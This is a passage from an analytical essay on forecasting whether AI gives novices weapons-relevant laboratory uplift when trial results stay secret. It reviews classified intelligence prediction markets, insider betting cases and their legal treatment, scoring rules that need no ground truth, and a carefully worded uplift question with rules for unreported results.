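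Public news probably settled most of the questions in the study. The study's example of detailed resolution rules requires a major news source to confirm the event, and administrators failed to resolve only two of the 105 questions. The market therefore mostly tested how well people with access to secrets could forecast events that would later become public. The outcome of an uplift question may itself stay secret, and the study provides very little evidence about how well cleared resolvers handle such cases.

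### The market against written reports

Stastny and Lehner tested whether the market was more accurate than reports by some of the agencies' leading experts. They drew their questions from 41 reports, published between October 2012 and May 2014, on more than 30 regions. After dropping the two unresolved questions and four spoiled by a distribution error, they had 99. Of these, 71 were precise and 28 were "fuzzy" because they kept vague phrases from the reports, such as "seek to confront". Administrators resolved the fuzzy questions at their own discretion.

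The reports expressed their forecasts in words such as "moderate confidence", which nobody can score directly, so five experienced analysts read them and stated the probability each report seemed to imply for each question. Stastny and Lehner compared each imputed probability with the market's forecast on the day the analyst submitted it. They measured error as the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so a 70% forecast has an error of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't.

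| Questions | Number | Average error, reports | Average error, market | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 71 | 0.412 | 0.305 | 0.107 |
| Fuzzy | 28 | 0.427 | 0.300 | 0.127 |
| All | 99 | 0.416 | 0.302 | 0.114 |

On average, the market's forecasts were 0.114 closer to ground truth, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The traders' newer information doesn't seem to explain this result. They had it because the questions reached the market between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, so the market's lead should have grown with the delay. Instead, the lead was 0.170 when the delay was 35 days or less and only 0.017 when it was more than 50 days. Even after the readers adjusted their imputed probabilities for recent events, their average error was 0.394.

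Neither the reports nor the market was well calibrated. The market gave 15 events a 60% to 80% chance, and four of them happened. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their questions were unusually hard. Their figures imply that about 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who gave every event an 18% chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, compared with the market's 0.188. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, but the comparison suggests that traders expected too many dramatic events. The experts who forecast the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial also gave estimates that were much too high.

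### Mandel's objections and the reply

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and doubted that the study had measured the reports. The readers had given their own forecasts just before imputing the reports' forecasts, and the two sets correlated at 0.52. Readers whose own forecasts were accurate also tended to impute accurate forecasts to the reports. Mandel concluded that Stastny and Lehner had in effect compared the market with five analysts outside it.

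Those analysts did about as well as the market when he used the Brier score, on which lower is better:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Imputed from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The difference between the market and the readers' first forecasts was not significant, and the readers' lead after reading the reports fell just short of significance. On Stastny and Lehner's measure, however, the market was more accurate than the readers' first forecasts, with an average error of 0.302 against 0.371. Mandel's choice, the Brier score, is better than their simple distance measure because a forecaster who thinks an event has an 18% chance scores best by announcing 18%, whereas under the distance measure she does best by announcing 0%.

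Mandel also listed reasons besides the wisdom of crowds why a market might outperform conventional analysis. Traders choose their topics, forecast when they like and can update, while managers usually shape what other analysts write about and when. The traders were also volunteers, who may have been unusually good with numbers. He proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in the usual way. Some of these analysts would use the agencies' standard verbal probabilities, and others would use numbers.

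In a published reply, the original researchers pointed out that two sets of forecasts about the same events will be correlated even if neither influences the other. They therefore compared each reader's imputed probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts. The average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both came from the same reader. By their rough estimate, the readers' own opinions accounted for about 12% of the variation in the imputed probabilities. They also said they had measured the reports as readers understood them, since a report need not have an exact probability behind it.

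The reply answers the complaint about the readers' bias fairly well. But it doesn't explain why single analysts matched the market, so the market's advantage over ordinary analysis remains unproven.

For uplift questions, the disagreement among the readers may matter more than the market's lead. Two or more readers imputed probabilities for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their answers differed by at least 50 percentage points, even though they were experienced analysts with the whole report in front of them. A cleared resolver could have as much trouble interpreting "meaningful uplift" in a classified report as a public resolver has interpreting a system card.

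### Why the forecasts had little effect

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals in 2021 and 2022 to find out why the agencies had made so little use of crowd forecasts. One interviewee estimated that analysts had cited the market in 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports in all the years it ran, or at most about two a year. The other interviews are consistent with that estimate.

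| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no professional incentive to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platform was hard to use | 8% |
| People did not trust methods they could not follow | 8% |

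Some interviewees thought that analysts and their managers feared a numerical record of their mistakes. One interviewee argued that most high-stakes foreign policy decisions don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. That difference matters more for AI uplift, because developers attach safeguards to thresholds. A department that tightened its rules at 30% would act on a forecast of 40% but not on one of 20%.

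The market also had no permanent owner. The National Intelligence Council took it over, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a mature system was outside their research mandate. The funding ended in 2020. Many interviewees thought a future platform would need a senior official to champion it, and they most often suggested that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence run it. Samotin and colleagues found most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects or their own research contacts, so the percentages may not represent the agencies as a whole. They recommend studying Cosmic Bazaar, the British intelligence community's forecasting programme, to learn how a platform's design affects its use.

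A successor need not be classified. Of the 18 interviewees who gave an opinion on this, nine wanted only an unclassified platform, six wanted one of each kind, and three wanted only a classified one. From 2010 to 2015, IARPA also paid for a forecasting tournament with volunteers from the general public, and Samotin and colleagues report that its forecasts were more accurate than the market's. The comparison shows that people can forecast world events very well without a clearance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of access to secrets, because the winning team asked people for probabilities directly, trained them and gave the best forecasters more weight.

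### Cleared panels for uplift questions

People without a clearance are at a much greater disadvantage on an uplift question, because a single unpublished ratio may decide it. A cleared resolver could read that ratio, check that the trial fits the question and record the true answer, so the question would not need a default-NO rule. Forecasters would be scored against what the study found, and officials would get probabilities from people with a meaningful track record.

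However, a developer's own trial normally isn't classified, so a cleared panel could see the results only if the developer agreed. A government panel would therefore work best for government tests. The running question covers any controlled study, so the panel would also need agreements with every developer before it could safely record a NO.

The people who ran the trial should not take part. If one of them traded on the ratio, the price would move towards 0% or 100% and reveal the result to everyone on the platform, including people with no reason to know it. Even the text of a question is an attention hazard if it names a dangerous technique. The platform could show such questions only to a small group, if it could find enough qualified people.

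Recruiting a panel to judge uplift could be difficult. Stastny and Lehner had to choose their readers from the limited number of people with access to the reports, and found five. No question had all five readers, and 16 had only one. An uplift panel would need people who are cleared, understand laboratory biology and had no part in the trial.

A small panel can still be accurate. If forecasters' errors are equally large on average and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging n forecasts reduces the mean squared error to a fraction

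ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of what one forecaster would have. This assumes that the forecasters are not all biased in the same direction. If ρ is 0.5, ten people cut the figure to 0.55 and 4,300 people cut it only to 0.50. Experts who read the same reports and know one another probably do make similar errors, so recruiting hundreds more of them would add little. It would help more to recruit a few people with different training, whose errors are less like the others'.

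### Secret questions with published scores

A cleared platform could publish its forecasters' accuracy without revealing what they forecast. Stastny and Lehner's paper is a precedent. It gives error rates and calibration figures for 99 questions but illustrates the questions with fictional examples. Readers can see that events with a market forecast of around 70% happened 27% of the time, but not which countries the questions were about.

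If officials released a single forecast from the platform, such as a 70% chance of a doubling in an unnamed trial, outsiders could use the platform's record to decide how much to trust it. But the 27% comes from only 15 events, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 52%. Governments may run only a few uplift trials a year, so building a useful record on uplift alone would take many years.

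The platform could build a track record faster by including questions on other topics, though skill at forecasting elections or border clashes may not carry over to laboratory work. Other studies have found much better calibration among intelligence analysts. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) discuss one in which Canadian analysts did surprisingly well, but they worry that it may not be comparable with earlier research. Such comparisons require care partly because a platform could look well calibrated just by asking easy questions.

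Published scores can also reveal answers. Suppose officials have released a forecast of 20% on a secret question. If the platform then publishes a Brier score of 0.64 for it, anyone can work out that the answer was YES, because a NO would have scored 0.04. Publishing only the average doesn't always prevent this. If the average is 0.100 after ten questions and 0.149 after eleven, the total has risen from 1.00 to about 1.64, so the eleventh question scored about 0.64.

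The platform can reduce this risk by publishing scores only for large batches, on fixed dates, and keeping individual forecasts secret. A score of 0.64 could then mean either a 20% forecast and a YES or an 80% forecast and a NO. Outsiders would still have to trust the platform's administrators, since they could not check the resolutions. An outside auditor with a clearance could check a random sample and attest that the scores were correct.

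### Public betting on secret outcomes

Traders on the classified market were supposed to use what they knew, and only people inside the system could see the price. On a public market with real money, insiders making the same trades can get rich and signal what they know to anyone watching the price.

US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. ABC News' *DOJ arrests soldier who made $400,000 betting on Maduro's removal* (2026) covered the arrest of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier who had helped with the operation. Prosecutors allege that he opened an account on Polymarket, a public prediction market, on 26 December 2025 and made about 13 bets on events in Venezuela before the raid, while he had classified information about it. According to CryptoPotato's *US Soldier Charged With Using Classified Intel to Win $400K on Polymarket*, the indictment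 puts his stakes at about $33,000 and his profit at about $410,000. Inquisitr's *U.S. Soldier Allegedly Made $400,000 in Prediction Market Bets Using Classified Information* reported that he pleaded not guilty.

An Irregular Warfare Initiative opinion piece describes the market's estimate of Maduro's removal jumping from 7% to 38% in less than two hours, about 40 minutes before the raid, with no news to explain it. It presents a hypothetical in which Maduro's guards notice the jump, but offers no evidence that they did. It also describes Israeli charges from February 2026 against a reservist and a civilian who allegedly used classified information to bet on the timing of strikes on Iran and won $150,000.

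Advance warning of a raid can get soldiers killed within the hour, whereas a leaked YES on the running question would reveal only that some model had helped novices in some trial. But a market on a named model and technique could point an attacker towards both. The price would also be poor evidence for everyone else, since a rich trader with no inside knowledge can move a small market.

The wording of the question can lead insiders to push the price down when they have evidence of uplift. Suppose a contract pays $1 if somebody publicly reports a doubling by the deadline, and it trades at $0.20. An employee who knows that the company's trial found a threefold effect, and that its lawyers will block publication, should buy NO for $0.80 and collect $1. If enough insiders do this, the price might fall to $0.05, and the public would conclude that uplift had become less likely just after a trial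 had found it. An executive who decides what the company publishes could place the bet first and then withhold the result.

### The law on trading on secrets

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's article claims that public servants can "legally and easily" profit from such bets. A federal court in New York has since taken a stricter view, refusing on 26 October to dismiss the charges against Van Dyke. Prosecutors had opposed his request for dismissal, as ABC News' *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026) reported in August.

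The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains the ruling. The court held that the Commodity Exchange Act, the main American law on futures and similar contracts, covers trading on misappropriated information, and that secret military plans can count as property under wire fraud law. It left for trial whether Van Dyke's contracts were "swaps", a type of contract the act regulates, and much of the case depends on the answer. The court also cited published reports that foreign adversaries routinely study prediction markets for clues about American operations.

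How the law would treat a bet on an uplift result depends partly on who holds the result. One provision of the act bars federal employees and agents from trading on nonpublic information from their work, and another bars anyone from misappropriating federal information to trade on it. Both could apply to a government tester who bet on a model's score, if the contract was a swap. Neither requires the information to be property. That could matter because an earlier court decided that confidential Medicare payment rates were regulatory information and not property, and a score that officials use to decide on a model's release looks somewhat similar.

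An employee who bet on her own company's private trial would not be using federal information. Prosecutors could argue that she had misappropriated her employer's secret, or charge her with wire fraud. For wire fraud, another earlier ruling requires confidential business information to have commercial value to the company. A reassuring ratio that the developer planned to advertise would probably qualify, but it is less clear that an alarming one it wanted to keep hidden would.

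On 19 November the Senate passed the Death Bets Act, which would ban contracts tied to death, terrorism, assassination and war, and sent it to the House of Representatives (The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026)). Regulators can already block contracts on war, terrorism or assassination, but they are not required to. On 20 November, two members of the House introduced a bill that would let whistleblowers report prediction market fraud anonymously to the Justice Department and possibly receive rewards, according to The Block's *Rep. Casten seeks to curb prediction market insider trading* (2026).

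The Death Bets Act would restrict which contracts markets may list, so it probably would not affect platforms where people forecast for points. The Act would clearly ban a contract on whether terrorists will use a biological weapon. The running question is about a laboratory study in which nobody is attacked, so a market could probably still list it, and people who had seen the study could still be tempted to bet.

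## Scoring forecasts when no outcome becomes public

People who bet on a raid can be paid because the raid eventually becomes public, but someone who forecasts a secret uplift result may wait decades for a Brier score because it can't be calculated without the outcome. Economists and psychologists have designed payment rules that avoid this wait by comparing people's answers with one another.

The economist John Maynard Keynes described the danger in this in 1936, when he compared investing to a newspaper contest that readers win by picking the faces most other readers will pick. A reader with unusual taste does badly, even if that taste is good.

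Suppose an employee has read her company's unpublished trial, which found a doubling, and puts the chance that the running question resolves YES at 95%. Everyone else has only public sources and puts it at about 20%. A good scoring rule would reward her for reporting 95%.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a psychologist at MIT, proposed asking each person two things: her own answer, and what share of the others will give each answer. A person who chooses answer k gets

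ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ is the share of people who gave a particular answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of people's predictions of that share (the nth root of the product of n predictions), and y is her own prediction. The weight α is any positive number.

The first term, the information score, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of a panel answer YES and the average prediction of that share was 20%, everyone who answered YES gets ln(0.30/0.20) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Everyone who answered NO gets ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The second term rewards accurate predictions of how the panel answers. It is zero for a perfect prediction and, with α = 1, about −0.03 for someone who predicted 20% YES.

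Honest answers earn higher expected scores because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes YES expects more YES answers than the rest of the panel does, so she expects YES to be more common than the panel predicts. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no panelist gains by answering dishonestly when everyone else is honest. His proof assumes a very large panel whose members start from the same prior beliefs and form their impressions independently, given the truth.

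According to MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page, Prelec's laboratory has applied the method to medical diagnosis, chess and political events, the last in a project linked to IARPA funding. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 study in which the method made people's answers to online surveys more honest.

The method can reveal a well-informed minority if that minority is large enough. In a panel of 100, the 30% might be 20 people guessing from public sources and 10 who have seen the trial. But a frightening news story could produce the same 30%, and the formula can't distinguish the two cases.

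A lone employee makes almost no difference. If her honest answer raises the YES share from 20% to 21%, she scores about 0.05. If only 15 of the 100, including her, answer YES, she scores ln(0.15/0.20), or −0.29, while people who wrongly answered NO score 0.06.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes a method for getting honest reviews of things like products and grant proposals, where often no later event shows which reviewer was right. Each reviewer reports only what she observed. An operator uses her report to calculate the probability that another reviewer will report each possible observation, then scores those probabilities against the other reviewer's actual report.

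In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of reviewers and a bad one pleases 45%. A reviewer who had a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next reviewer will have a good one. If the operator paid reviewers only when their answers matched, she would therefore claim to have been pleased.

Peer prediction removes that temptation. If she reports honestly, the operator forecasts a 54% chance of a good report, and her expected score on a logarithmic scale is

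0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69.

If she lies, the operator forecasts 71% and her expected score falls to

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75.

This works only if she expects the others to be honest. If every reviewer always claims to be pleased, the operator forecasts 71% each time and everyone scores ln 0.71, or −0.34. Honest reviewers average about −0.63 with the same numbers. So they would all do better by praising the product without trying it, and none would gain by being the only honest one. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports no longer depend on what anyone observed. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could collude to raise their payments.

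This scoring method is harder to apply to uplift questions. The operator needs figures like the 85% and 45%, which Miller and colleagues would estimate from past ratings. A shopping website has plenty of past ratings, but there have been very few uplift trials. The employee also knows that the other panellists haven't seen the trial, and the operator's calculation doesn't account for this. If she reports YES, the operator will overestimate how likely the others are to agree, so she may score better by reporting NO. Miller and colleagues would solve this by letting her report her extra knowledge too, but her employer probably forbids that.

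### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed a simpler rule. They recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate groups, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict their answer by researching it carefully herself.

In one example of the risk of laziness, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. All three could write zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if everybody knows that one of the three always does the modelling, and believes that careful work leads to the same answer, the group can win only by writing 500 million.

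Karger and colleagues tested the rule in June 2021 on ten short-term questions about topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 members of the public took part, along with 17 superforecasters. In each of the two groups with an accuracy reward, the five best forecasters would win $100. The table gives median standardised errors, where lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of best estimate | Error across the whole range given |
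|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No reward for accuracy | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The Brier and reciprocal groups did not differ significantly on best estimates, the main measure (P = 0.40), and both beat the group without an accuracy reward. On the secondary measure, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group (P = 0.03).

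This is good evidence that people will work as hard to match a skilled panel's forecasts as to predict real outcomes. It is weaker evidence that the rule works without ground truth, because the reciprocal group had to match the superforecasters, who were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. Everyone could also look up much the same public information.

A second study, closer to the intended use, took place in the summer of 2020. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths with and without each of 13 policies or policy combinations, and each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's medians. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021.

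They agreed with one another but still underestimated deaths. The median forecast without a sudden change in policy was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. Later research supported some of the policy rankings, such as the low ranking of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to the high ranking of stay-at-home orders. In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

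Karger and colleagues recognise that a forecaster has a reason to ignore private evidence, such as an untranslated article that the other group hasn't seen. They recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a locked company file, each person's chance might be 0.1%, which makes the chance that all 50 miss it 95%. Even someone who did find the file would have to persuade her teammates, since one person hardly moves a median.

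The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows how scoring forecasts against a panel can penalize the more accurate ones. Forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, but only 5.2% did. If the result had stayed secret and a platform had scored people against a panel with a median of 27%, a forecast of 5% would have been scored as 22 percentage points too low, while a forecast of 27% would have received a perfect score.

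### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use a late forecast in place of the outcome. Their market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and announces a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, α.
3. When it closes, the last forecast becomes the reference, r.
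4. The last k forecasters get a flat fee. Everyone else gets r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)], where p is the previous forecast and q is her own.

If a forecaster moves the market from 20% to 40% and the final forecast is 70%, she gets about 0.40. If the final forecast is back at 20%, she loses about 0.09. To pay an average of 20 people by the formula and five the flat fee, the organiser sets α at 1/25, or 4%.

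The gap of k people prevents manipulation. A forecaster has an incentive to push the reference towards certainty, because under this scoring two people who both announce 99% lose only 0.06 each, while two who both announce 50% lose 0.69. But she can't push it far if enough independent evidence arrives after her forecast. The market also handles the uninformative equilibrium better than basic peer prediction does, because if everybody repeats the previous forecast, q equals p and the payment is zero.

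Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under five assumptions. They assume that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, share a prior, and have evidence that is independent given the truth. They also assume that different evidence always leads to a different forecast, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones saw, and that each forecaster has some evidence but not overwhelming evidence.

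A secret uplift result violates the last assumption in two ways, since most forecasters have almost no evidence of their own and the employee has nearly conclusive evidence. The number of later forecasters needed rises steeply as their evidence gets weaker. Let δ measure how differently a forecaster's evidence tends to look when the answer is YES and when it is NO, with zero meaning that the evidence is uninformative. Suppose every possible piece of evidence has at least a 10% chance of turning up. The paper's formula then requires 52 later forecasters if δ is 0.1, and 538 if δ is 0.01, to guarantee that a forecaster's honest belief is within one percentage point of what she expects the reference to be.

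When the employee moves the market from 20% to 95%, the others have to decide whether she knows something or is bluffing. In the model, they may ignore a forecast that doesn't fit any evidence they think she could have.

| What later forecasters do | Final forecast | Her payment |
|---|---|---|
| Believe her | 95% | 1.34 |
| Ignore her | 20% | −1.91 |

She breaks even only if the final forecast is about 64%, so she needs to be fairly confident that strangers will believe her.

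Srinivasan and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and they name empirical tests as the most important next step. They say earlier tests of related methods were limited and had mixed results.

Researchers ran one real market on whether scientific findings would replicate, but settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. Its forecasts eventually proved right for about 75% of the findings. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues convincingly that this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders thought they were betting on the replications. If traders in an ordinary market know that it will settle at the final price, they have no reason to care about anything except what other traders will pay.

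### Where these scores are still useful

A platform could use one of these methods for an interim score, then replace it with a Brier score when a sealed result opens. Suppose the interim score is reciprocal, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the other group's median, m. It becomes final only if the result never opens. If s is the chance that the result opens, and that chance doesn't depend on what the result is, a forecaster who believes q does best to announce

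p = sq + (1 − s)m.

If the report has a 90% chance of being opened, the employee should announce 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%, or 87.5%. If the chance is 50%, she should announce 57.5%. A firm opening date therefore makes the interim score nearly harmless. But if she knows that her company opens only reassuring reports, she knows this one will stay sealed and should announce 20% like everyone else.

Srinivasan and colleagues would also allow an organiser to have trusted people make the last forecasts in a market. These could be cleared forecasters who had read the study, and scoring against their forecasts would reward the employee properly. But a final price near 100% would in effect publish a verdict, and officials willing to release one could just give it to the resolver.

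The methods make more sense when everyone on the panel has seen the evidence and the hard part is judging it. Several specialists might read the same confidential trial report and each decide whether it shows "meaningful uplift". Experienced intelligence analysts often disagreed widely about what a single report implied, so there would be some benefit in paying reviewers to read carefully. Peer prediction could reward careful reading if the organiser had enough past judgements to set the probabilities. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each reviewer against several others and averaging the results, which reduces the effect of luck.

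Reciprocal scoring also suits questions that no study will ever answer, such as how much a proposed safeguard would have reduced uplift in a past trial. No insider knows the answer, so the rule doesn't penalize anyone for knowing it, although a whole panel can still be wrong in the same direction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, for long-range scenarios and other subjects that are hard to score objectively. A platform that uses both should report the two scores separately, because a forecaster who makes the same mistakes as her colleagues can earn an excellent reciprocal score.

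## Writing the question and its fallback rules

A question writer can prevent many of these problems by stating in advance which evidence counts and how the question resolves if none appears. Several questions about AI uplift already exist, and most are much clearer about the evidence than about how they resolve without it.

### Existing questions

On Manifold, people trade play money on questions that other users write and usually resolve themselves. *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* asks about people with a high-school education and runs to the end of 2029. Its price implied a 70% chance, based on very little trading. The question resolves YES if any one of five events happens.

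| Event that resolves the market as YES | If the evidence stays secret |
|---|---|
| The British or American AI institute, the Frontier Model Forum or the International AI Safety Report states that AI has materially lowered barriers for non-experts | Works, because a bare statement is enough, unless the institute has stopped publishing |
| A peer-reviewed government study or an official red-team exercise demonstrates the effect | Fails, because the resolver can't see what a classified exercise demonstrated |
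| A peer-reviewed study in a leading venue shows extensive evidence from two models, or one in a lesser venue gets a good replication within two years | Fails, because the study has to be public |
| Officials document an attack or foiled attempt in which AI materially helped someone with no science education after high school | Often works, since court records are usually public |
| New AI regulations or export controls cite the risk from non-experts | Works, but regulators can act on a suspicion |

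The market could therefore resolve YES because a regulator was cautious, even if nobody had measured uplift, or NO after a secret exercise had found a large effect. The criteria don't mention withheld evidence or silence. They also name the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI and has since changed its name again. Metaculus normally replaces a defunct source with a functional equivalent, but that doesn't help if officials have told the replacement to stop publishing.

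Other Manifold markets each solve part of the problem. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher*, about one of the company's safety levels, requires an announcement made "clearly, credibly, and without hedging", and otherwise resolves as NO. *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* fixes the definitions as they stood on 19 December 2023, so a later change of framework can't alter them. One of its answers is "None known to be reached", which accurately describes what a resolver can establish.

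A trader on Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* doubted that developers would announce such a capability and asked how the question's creator would treat a vague statement. The creator replied that "extensive capacity to aid with bioweapon production" would be too vague, but that he would lean towards YES if a developer reported rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge. He considered this roughly equivalent to Anthropic's ASL-3 or OpenAI's High. But both companies first applied those labels as a precaution, without having established that their models had the capability.

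Only one of these markets has a rule for non-disclosure. Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* resolves as N/A, Manifold's term for a cancelled market, six months after Anthropic announces a policy that would prevent disclosure. If Anthropic withheld the result without announcing a policy, the rule would not apply, and the market could in principle have stayed open until its listed closing year of 10000.

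Another approach is to ask experts. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was a proposed group of volunteers with technical knowledge of AI who would settle questions that are hard to write precisely. They could also have judged what an experiment would have shown if somebody had run it. The plan called for at least five members, who would decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote and would not have to give reasons. Such a council could decide whether a published result counts as "significant uplift", but it would have no more access to a withheld result than anyone else, so it could only estimate what that result was.

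### The running question, rewritten

The new version asks what a resolver can check, and its title makes this clear:

> *Will a listed source report by 31 December 2028 that novices with a frontier AI model completed a weapons-relevant laboratory workflow at least twice as often as novices with only the internet, in a study that finished by 31 December 2027?* The study must have randomly assigned at least 30 novices to each group. A novice has at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and a frontier model is one that its developer ranked among its most capable when the study began. Harmless proxies count as weapons-relevant if they need similar skills. The share of the AI group that completed the whole workflow must be at least twice the internet group's, and the difference must be statistically significant on a test that the researchers chose before unblinding. If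 nobody in the internet group succeeded, any significant advantage counts as a doubling. The listed sources, in order of priority, are (a) a signed statement by an outside evaluator who examined the participants' individual results, (b) the study's own paper or the verdict promised in a public register, and (c) an official statement by the organisation that ran the study. A renamed or successor organisation counts as the original. If sources disagree about a study, the resolver follows the highest-ranked one, but if sources of equal rank disagree, the result counts as unreported. The source must give both success rates and the outcome of the test, or state plainly whether the result met both requirements. "Cannot rule out", "treated as High", "threshold reached", "meaningful uplift" and ratios of average scores do not count. The source may leave out the workflow's name, the protocol and other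 hazardous detail if it states that the missing material could not change whether the result met both requirements. Otherwise the result counts as unreported. The resolver ignores leaked documents, anonymous claims and second-hand accounts, even if they look authentic, but counts a public statement by a listed source even if a leak prompted it. Forecasting closes on 31 December 2027, and the question resolves as YES as soon as a report meets these rules. If none has done so by 31 December 2028, the question resolves as Ambiguous if a qualifying study's result is unreported and a listed source has said, or a public register shows, that the study finished. In all other cases it resolves as NO. If a listed source reports a missing result by 31 December 2032, the platform corrects the resolution.

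### Reasons for the main rules

Metaculus asks writers to avoid titles that give a mistaken impression of how the question might resolve. A policy adviser who reads only this title will at least see that the forecast is about a report.

The significance rule in clause 2 excludes most lucky results. Suppose 6% of novices would complete the workflow with or without AI. In a trial with 80 people per group, the AI group would still have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least twice as often as the control group. Requiring a significant difference reduces the chance of a false YES to 2.5% or less. But a trial of that size would usually miss a real doubling from 6% to 12%, so a NO is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. A developer that promises a verdict in a register would need to include the significance test in its wording too.

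Clause 3 reverses the order of sources in Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk*, which relies on developers' own reports and turns to independent parties if people believe the developers are untrustworthy. Somebody would have to make that judgement after seeing the reports, when traders already have money on the answer. Ranking an outside evaluator first avoids the need for that judgement.

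Clause 7 gives a study a year to report. If a study ended on the last eligible day and took as long to appear as Hong and colleagues' trial did, it would come out on 28 June 2028, so a six-month window would leave only two days to spare. Many studies take longer, so the text allows corrections until 2032. Metaculus already lets questions resolve on early results and change if the final results contradict them.

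The fallback rule is the hardest choice. If the question resolved as NO whenever no findings were published, many hidden findings of uplift would be recorded as NO. But if a NO required proof that no study had found a doubling, the question could realistically only resolve as YES or be annulled, and Metaculus warns that this biases a question. Clause 8 therefore distinguishes between cases where a study is known to exist but its findings are unreported and cases where no study is known. A NO can still be wrong if somebody has kept a study's existence secret.

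The question could also resolve to a probability. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends this for ambiguous outcomes, where a resolver might decide that something "counts as 75% YES". This makes sense when an event partly happened, but a withheld ratio is either at least two or it isn't, so the resolver could choose a percentage only by guessing how often developers hide bad results. The same post accepts N/A when the criteria specify it in advance.

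A drawback of clause 8 is that one organisation can leave everyone without a score by announcing a study and never reporting it, even if three other studies have published clear results below two. Forecasters will find this annoying, but it is correct if the question is whether any study found a doubling, because the unreported study might have found one.

### Linked questions

A single forecast combines beliefs about research, publication and AI. Three linked questions about one study separate them:

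1. Will researchers enter a qualifying study in a public register by 30 June 2027, before its first session?
2. If they do, will a listed source report its result by 31 December 2028, in wording that satisfies clauses 4 and 5?
3. If a source does, will the result meet clause 2?

Suppose forecasters give these chances of 60%, 70% and 30%. The chance that a study is registered, reports its result and shows a doubling is

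0.60 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.126, or about 13%.

The forecast on the rewritten question could be somewhat higher, because that question also covers unregistered studies and later registrations. If officials then stop publishing and the second forecast falls to 35%, the product falls to about 6%. An adviser who sees all three forecasts can tell that the drop comes from publication, because the third is still 30%.

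That 30% applies only to results that become public. To estimate the chance that a registered study finds a doubling, whether or not anyone reports it, a forecaster also needs *w*, the chance that a withheld result shows one:

0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × *w*.

This gives 21% if no withheld result shows a doubling and 51% if every one does. If she thinks 60% of the withheld results do, her estimate is 39%. A fourth question could be about what a sealed report will show when it is unsealed, but it would need a firm unsealing date.

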